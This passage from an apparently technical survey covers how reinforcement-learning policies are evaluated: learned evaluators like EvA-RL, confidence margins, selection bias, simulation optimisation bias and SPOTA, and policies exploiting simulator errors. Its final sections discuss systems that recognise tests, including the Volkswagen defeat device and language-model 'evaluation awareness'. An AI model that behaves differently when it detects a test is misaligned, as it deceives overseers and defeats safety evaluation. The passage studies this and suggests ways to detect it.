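The assessment is short because the evaluator has already learned from abundant deployment data. In the arcade games, each policy update used 64 copies of the deployment environment for 100 steps each, or 6,400 transitions, while an assessment uses $5 \times 10 = 50$ transitions. A training run of 10 million transitions contains as much deployment experience as 50,000 full episodes of 200 steps.

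An engineer with that much access to deployment could test the policy there directly. The 6,400 transitions of the last update are equivalent to 32 full episodes, and they come from a policy almost identical to the final one. Off-policy methods are meant for cases where the new policy can't run in deployment, so beating them doesn't show that EvA-RL is better than a direct test using its own training data.

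The training data also make it hard to tell how much the five assessment rollouts contribute. Late in training, successive policies are very similar, so an evaluator could predict their values fairly well from the deployment start state alone, as an ordinary value network does. Training the same transformer without the assessment returns would show how much they improve its predictions. A harder test would use policies from separate training runs, some good and some bad, because the evaluator would need the assessment to distinguish them.

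The penalty itself may add little accuracy when the evaluator keeps learning. In the earlier version's arcade-game results, raising $\beta$ lowered the return but barely reduced the prediction error. Most of the accuracy seems to have come from training the evaluator on recent policies, which doesn't require changing the policy's objective.

EvA-RL's division of effort still makes sense in some cases. A company might train on a fleet of real machines for months and later need a quick check after each small update. Training then produces the deployment data anyway, and each later assessment takes little effort. With policy evaluation networks, the episodes used to train the evaluator must be run separately. Harb and colleagues ran 100,000 for the cart task, so if testing a policy directly takes 100 episodes, the evaluator saves effort only after 1,000 further policies.

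EvA-RL is hardest to apply where a short test is most needed, because its evaluator has to be trained on deployment returns. If safety rules prevent a new insulin controller from treating patients, there are no such returns. Returns from simulated patients could be used instead, but the evaluator would then predict performance on simulated patients, which still differs from performance on real ones.

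Deshmukh and colleagues identify two limitations in their assessment's design. They sampled the start states at random from an ordinary policy's rollouts, and a more systematic choice might reveal more about a policy. The evaluator also receives only the start states and returns, although full rollouts contain more information. For example, a robot that walks steadily and one that is about to fall may have the same return after 25 steps from the same start state. The evaluator must then make the same prediction for both, although their recorded movements might distinguish them.

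### Evaluators that predict whole rollouts

Other learned evaluators predict the policy's actions and observations rather than only its value. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) studies world models for this purpose. Like the Veo video model, these generate what the policy would observe after each action. The paper judges them by how well their scores preserve real success rates, rankings and risks, since a realistic-looking video can still show the wrong outcome.

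A world model can show why it predicts a failure, whereas EvA-RL gives only a single number. But the world model can mispredict what happens next, and the program or person scoring the video can misjudge whether the task succeeded. *Physical AI* reports that the video model Ctrl-World's predictions match real-robot results on whether a policy follows instructions but underestimate how often it completes the task, because of errors in contact and motion.

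### What a user needs before relying on a prediction

EvA-RL predicts a value without a confidence interval. Repeating the five assessments shows how much the prediction varies by chance, but not how far the evaluator's predictions are from the true value. *Physical AI* recommends validating predictive evaluators against paired real-world results, including scores, rankings and types of failure, and recalibrating them whenever the evaluator changes. In EvA-RL the evaluator changes throughout training, so the user would have to freeze the final version before validating it.

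To obtain an interval, the user can test the frozen evaluator on 19 policies that were not used to train it, comparing each prediction with the policy's measured deployment performance. If the new policy comes from the same source as these 19, the chance that its error is the largest of the 20 is one in 20. The largest of the 19 errors is therefore a valid 95% margin for the next prediction. Nineteen checkpoints from one training run would not be suitable, because they are too similar to each other and may all differ from the next run in the same way. With 100 deployment rollouts per policy, this check takes 1,900 rollouts, which is reasonable only if the user will go on to evaluate many policies.

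The margin also holds only if neither the assessment environment nor the deployment environment changes. If a new floor makes a robot slip more often in deployment, but the assessment still uses the old floor, the assessment returns will not change and the prediction will be too high. The user would need new deployment results to notice the error. A policy from a different training method also needs its own validation, because EvA-RL's penalty makes only the policies trained with it easier to evaluate.

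If the new policy can run in deployment a few times, the user can correct the prediction with the control-variate method. The learned evaluator replaces the simulator, and the correction uses trials that were not in the evaluator's training data. The gain is modest because the evaluator cannot predict chance events within a rollout. With the earlier variances of 0.06 between scenarios and 0.10 within them, 20 trials and a perfect evaluator give a variance of $0.10/20 = 0.005$, the same as 32 trials without an evaluator.

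## What happens when policies are trained or selected on the assessment

The error estimates so far assume that the developer fixed the policy before the test. Developers often use test scores to choose among policies, or train a policy in the simulator they later test it in, and both practices tend to make the score too high. The score can also be misleading if the policy recognises the test and behaves differently during it.

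### Choosing the best of many policies

Suppose a developer has 50 policies, each with a true success rate of 0.80, and gives each one 20 rollouts. A single policy has a 6.9% chance of at least 19 successes:

$$0.8^{20} + 20 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{19} = 0.069 .$$

The chance that at least one of the 50 does this well is $1 - 0.931^{50}$, or 97%, and the chance that at least one succeeds every time is 44%. Each of the 50 scores is correct on average, but the best score averages 0.97, which is 0.17 above the winning policy's success rate. With 100 rollouts per policy, the best score would still be too high by about 0.09.

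Choosing the policy with the best score is still worthwhile if the policies' true success rates differ. If those rates average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a policy that succeeds in 20 of 20 rollouts has an expected true success rate of about 0.85, which is above average but much lower than its score of 1.00.

The simplest remedy is to test the winning policy on fresh rollouts and ignore those used to select it. Luck in the first test does not carry over to the second, so a policy with a true success rate of 0.80 will succeed in 16 of 20 fresh rollouts on average and has only a 7% chance of reaching 19 again.

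Alternatively, the developer can keep the original rollouts and correct the confidence limit for 50 comparisons, by dividing the permitted error of 5% by 50, much as GS and colleagues did for their nine noise settings. For 20 successes in 20 rollouts, the lower limit on the success rate is then

$$\left(\frac{0.05}{50}\right)^{1/20} = 0.71,$$

instead of 0.86 without the correction. With 95% confidence, all 50 limits hold at once, so the winner's does too, even if the policies ran in the same scenarios.

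Testing the winner on fresh rollouts usually takes fewer rollouts than using the corrected limit. To show a success rate of at least 0.85 from a perfect record, the corrected limit needs 43 rollouts for each of the 50 policies, or 2,150 in total, while a fresh test of the winner needs 19.

The same bias can arise within a single training run if the program periodically tests the current policy and saves the best one so far, a practice that Vandergrift and colleagues describe. Fifty such tests give as many chances for a lucky score as testing 50 separate policies, so the saved policy also needs to be evaluated on fresh rollouts. Repeated submissions to an outside tester cause a similar problem. If a test passes a substandard policy 5% of the time, a vendor who submits ten such policies has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through.

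Fresh rollouts in the same simulator remove the luck but not the representativeness gap. Suppose the 50 policies perform equally well in deployment, but their gaps vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. Even with unlimited simulated rollouts, the policy with the best score will have a gap about 0.11 larger than average, because the best score goes to the policy that benefits most from the simulator's errors. The gaps of the five controllers in Hickok's trials varied by more than this. Only deployment trials of the winning policy would reveal its gap.

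### Training in the simulator that supplies the score

Training is a much larger search than choosing among 50 policies. A learning algorithm tries thousands of small changes and keeps those that raise the simulated return, including any that raise it only because the simulator is wrong.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, give this effect a precise definition. They train a policy in $n$ simulators whose physical settings $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$, such as masses and friction, come from a chosen probability distribution. This practice is called *domain randomisation*. If $J(\theta, \xi)$ is the expected return of a policy with weights $\theta$ in a simulator with settings $\xi$, training maximises the average

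$$\hat J_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta, \xi_i),$$

while the developer wants a high average over the whole distribution, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\xi[J(\theta,\xi)]$. The *simulation optimisation bias* is the expected best training score minus the best score that any policy can achieve over the whole distribution:

$$b_n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_\theta J(\theta) \ge 0 .$$

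The average difference between the selected policy's training score and $\max_\theta J(\theta)$ can't be negative. The policy that is best over the whole distribution of simulators is one of the candidates in training, and its average training score is $\max_\theta J(\theta)$. The policy that training selects scores at least as well as this one in the sampled simulators.

For example, suppose a robot can drive fast or slowly, and half the floors are slippery. Driving fast scores 1.0 on dry floors and 0.40 on slippery ones, for an average of 0.70. Driving slowly is the better policy because it scores 0.80 on both. A developer who trains in one simulator with a randomly chosen floor gets a fast policy that scores 1.0 if the floor is dry, and a slow one that scores 0.80 if it is slippery. The average training score is therefore 0.90, compared with the better policy's true average of 0.80, so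 the bias is 0.10. With two randomly chosen floors, the bias falls to 0.05. Muratore and colleagues prove in general that the bias does not increase as the number of simulators grows.

The trained policy's own score is too high by more than this. In the example with one floor, the policy averages only 0.75 over both kinds of floor, which is 0.15 below its average training score. Of that difference, 0.05 is the *optimality gap*, the return the developer loses by deploying this policy instead of the best one.

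### Using the bias as a stopping rule

Muratore and colleagues can't calculate the bias directly, because that would require the best possible policy. Their algorithm, SPOTA, estimates an upper limit on the optimality gap instead, by checking how much further training would improve the policy in simulators it has not seen:

1. Train a candidate policy in a set of randomly drawn simulators.
2. Draw several new sets, and train a reference policy in each, starting from the candidate.
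3. Run the candidate and each reference policy in that reference policy's simulators, with the same start states and sensor noise, and record how much better the reference policy does.
4. Calculate an upper confidence limit on the average difference by bootstrapping.
5. Stop if the limit is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, repeat the process with more simulators.

The reference policies have an unfair advantage because each is tested in the simulators it was trained in. The average difference therefore includes the simulation optimisation bias as well as the candidate's optimality gap. With perfect training it equals their sum, so a small difference means both are small. In practice, training sometimes produces a reference policy that is worse than the candidate. SPOTA then searches the other reference policies for a better one, and counts the difference as zero if there is none.

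The experiments used two real machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and one that balances a pole on a moving cart. Policies trained in a single simulator with the manufacturer's settings solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and all 10 with the pole. SPOTA's policies transferred to the real machines in most cases.

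That is good evidence for varying the simulator but weaker evidence for the stopping rule, because EPOpt, which also varies the simulator but has no such rule, transferred in most cases too. The rule also takes a lot of computation, because every round trains all the reference policies. It assumes that the real machine lies within the range of simulated settings, which Muratore and colleagues acknowledge nobody can guarantee. If every simulator omits the wear on a gear, the estimated gap can be close to zero for a policy that fails on the worn machine.

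A developer who only wants to know how inflated the training score is can run an easier check that needs no reference policies. The policy's average score in newly drawn simulators is an unbiased estimate of $J(\theta)$, so the training score minus this average estimates the inflation. Like the method that uses reference policies, this check misses faults that all the simulators share.

### Recent measurements of exploited simulators

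Yu, Huey and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence from real robots in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026). They started with policies trained on human demonstrations for eight tasks with a multi-fingered hand, then trained them further by reinforcement learning in simulation. Without constraints, the policies reached high success rates in simulation but did far worse on the real hand. In a ball-pushing task, the policy learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball, which worked only with the simulator's contact physics. When screwing in a light bulb, another policy twisted so forcefully that it pulled the stand off the table.

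Penalising departures from the demonstrations helped only at the right strength. When Yu and colleagues tried five strengths in one task, weak penalties gave high simulated scores but poor transfer, while strong ones preserved the original policy's mistakes. The best setting raised real success from 30% to 60%.

Their own method, SCORE, freezes the original policy, which turns random noise and an observation into an action. A second network learns in simulation which noise to feed in, so the robot is limited to actions that the original policy could already produce, plus a small correction. Average real success over the eight tasks rose from 37.8% to 89.9%, compared with 59.5% for the best alternative. Each task had 8 to 24 real trials, so the individual rates are uncertain, but the average gain is far too large to be chance. SCORE can't create skills that the demonstrations lack, so a policy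 trained to grasp cups could not learn to pinch a carrot this way.

A policy can also exploit simulator errors that affect how a run is scored. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) studies a task in which a robot moves a can next to a pot. In simulation, a hard shove can push the pot far enough for the program to record a success, but on the real robot the same shove moves the pot much less. One training method used the shove in 5 of 25 real trials and placed the can cleanly in only 2, while the paper's own method never used it and made 6 clean placements. The difference between 2 and 6 could easily be chance, but the fault is visible in recordings of the shove.

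Simulators that are trained networks may also make arbitrary predictions outside their training data. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, trained walking policies in several such networks and tested them in a conventional physics simulator. Three policies, from networks that Singh had rebuilt, had predicted returns of 3.79 to 5.13, compared with 2.07 for a policy from the original published network. In the physics simulator, those three policies fell in every episode, while the policy from the published network fell in 10% of episodes.

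The rebuilt networks had learned from 200 seconds of flawless walking, so they almost never predicted a fall. The failed policies also reached states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than a working policy did.

Singh trained 18 copies of the original network further on new physics data. All 18 predicted the robot's movement better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced policies that failed. Running a trusted walking policy inside each network was a much better guide to how well the new policies walked, and two measures from this check had rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.84 with walking performance. But all the networks in this comparison descend from the same original, and a team building its first simulator may have no trusted policy. The study also has a single author and involves one robot model and no hardware.

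In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a case without noticeable exploitation. They trained a robot-arm policy for 200 steps inside a video model and measured its success both there and in a physics simulator. The video model's estimate rose from 60.1% to 71.9%, while success in the physics simulator rose from 61.7% to 73.2%. The estimate was slightly too low both before and after training.

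Several differences probably explain the contrast with Singh's results. Davies and colleagues trained their video model on about 30,000 hours of robot data, started from a policy that could already do the task, and deliberately kept its training short. Singh's policies trained for 500 updates, each with 4,096 simulated robots taking 100 steps, or about 200 million steps in total. A longer, less constrained search is more likely to find an error, so one good result after 200 training steps does not show that the estimate would stay accurate after 20,000.

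Exploiting a simulator's errors raises the simulated score, but that score can still be too low overall, as in *SimFoundry*. Training policies in such a simulator might narrow the gap between simulated and real scores without making the simulator more accurate. The warning sign is a change in the gap during training, which a developer can look for by testing a few saved policies in an independently built simulator, or on the real system if that is safe. If the training score keeps rising while the independent score falls, further training is only fitting the simulator's errors. Deshmukh and colleagues' evaluation-aware training, which optimises a policy partly on how well its assessment predicts its return, also needs this check.

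### Systems that recognise a test

A test can be inaccurate even if nobody selected or trained the system on its score. If the system can detect that it is being tested, it can follow one rule in the test and another in deployment. Volkswagen deliberately built such a controller. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of installing software in about 482,000 diesel cars that detected emissions tests. In these tests the car stands on rollers, so its wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still. The software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, where, according to the EPA, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

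More tests on the rollers would have produced the same reassuring result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. In a 2014 report for the International Council on Clean Transportation, they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the emissions limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met it on the rollers. Another manufacturer's car mostly stayed within the limit on the road too, so road driving alone did not explain the excess.

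An evaluator can check for recognition by changing only the suspected cue. On the rollers, a tester could turn the steering wheel slightly and measure the emissions again. For a policy with pass-or-fail results, about 50 rollouts with the cue and 50 without would usually be enough to detect a fall in the success rate from 0.95 to 0.75, but detecting a fall from 0.95 to 0.93 would take more than 2,000 of each. The check can also miss a system that uses a cue the evaluator has not thought of.

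AI agents based on language models sometimes mention in their written reasoning that a task looks like a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that this *evaluation awareness* rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Awareness alone does not show that behaviour changed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study that separates recognising a test from acting on it, and another in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between the two contexts. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out. Any change in behaviour could bias the assessment in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it infers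 that its actions have no real consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often. More realistic tests may help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's awareness was much closer to its real-use level in simulated deployments than in traditional evaluations.

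### Which remedy addresses which problem

| Remedy | Selection | Training | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out scenarios | Yes, if used once | Only overfitting to the training scenarios | No |
| Varied simulators | No | Yes, except for faults they all share | No |
| Hidden test conditions | Only if they stop developers from tuning to the test | Same | Yes, if they remove the cues |
| Early deployment data | Yes, if collected after the choice | Yes | Yes, if the system can't tell a trial period from normal use |

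Held-out scenarios become less useful with repeated use. If a developer tests each of 50 revisions on them and keeps the one that scores best, the scenarios have become another selection test, and the developer needs new ones to evaluate the chosen policy. Held-out scenarios also run in the same simulator, so a policy that exploits the simulator's contact physics will do just as well in them.

Training on varied simulators makes it harder for a policy to rely on one particular simulator error. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that, if the set of simulators is finite or varies smoothly, the loss of a policy trained this way, relative to the best policy for the real environment, grows more slowly than the episode length. The result concerns the policy's performance, not the accuracy of its score, and assumes that the simulators cover the real environment.

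Keeping the conditions secret makes a test harder to recognise and prepare for. Soon after the Volkswagen case became public, the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests under other driving conditions, without saying which. Secrecy is not enough if the setting itself reveals that it is a test, as simulated camera images may. The evaluator then has to test the system where it will be deployed.

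Early deployment data can reveal all three problems because they measure the result that the other tests are meant to predict. Suppose the developer releases the winner of the 50 policies because it scored 0.97, and it fails in 4 of its first 20 deployment runs. If the score were right, the chance of 4 or more failures would be only 0.3%. But failures in deployment can harm real users or damage equipment. The early runs also need to resemble later use, and 20 runs are too few to reveal rare failures.
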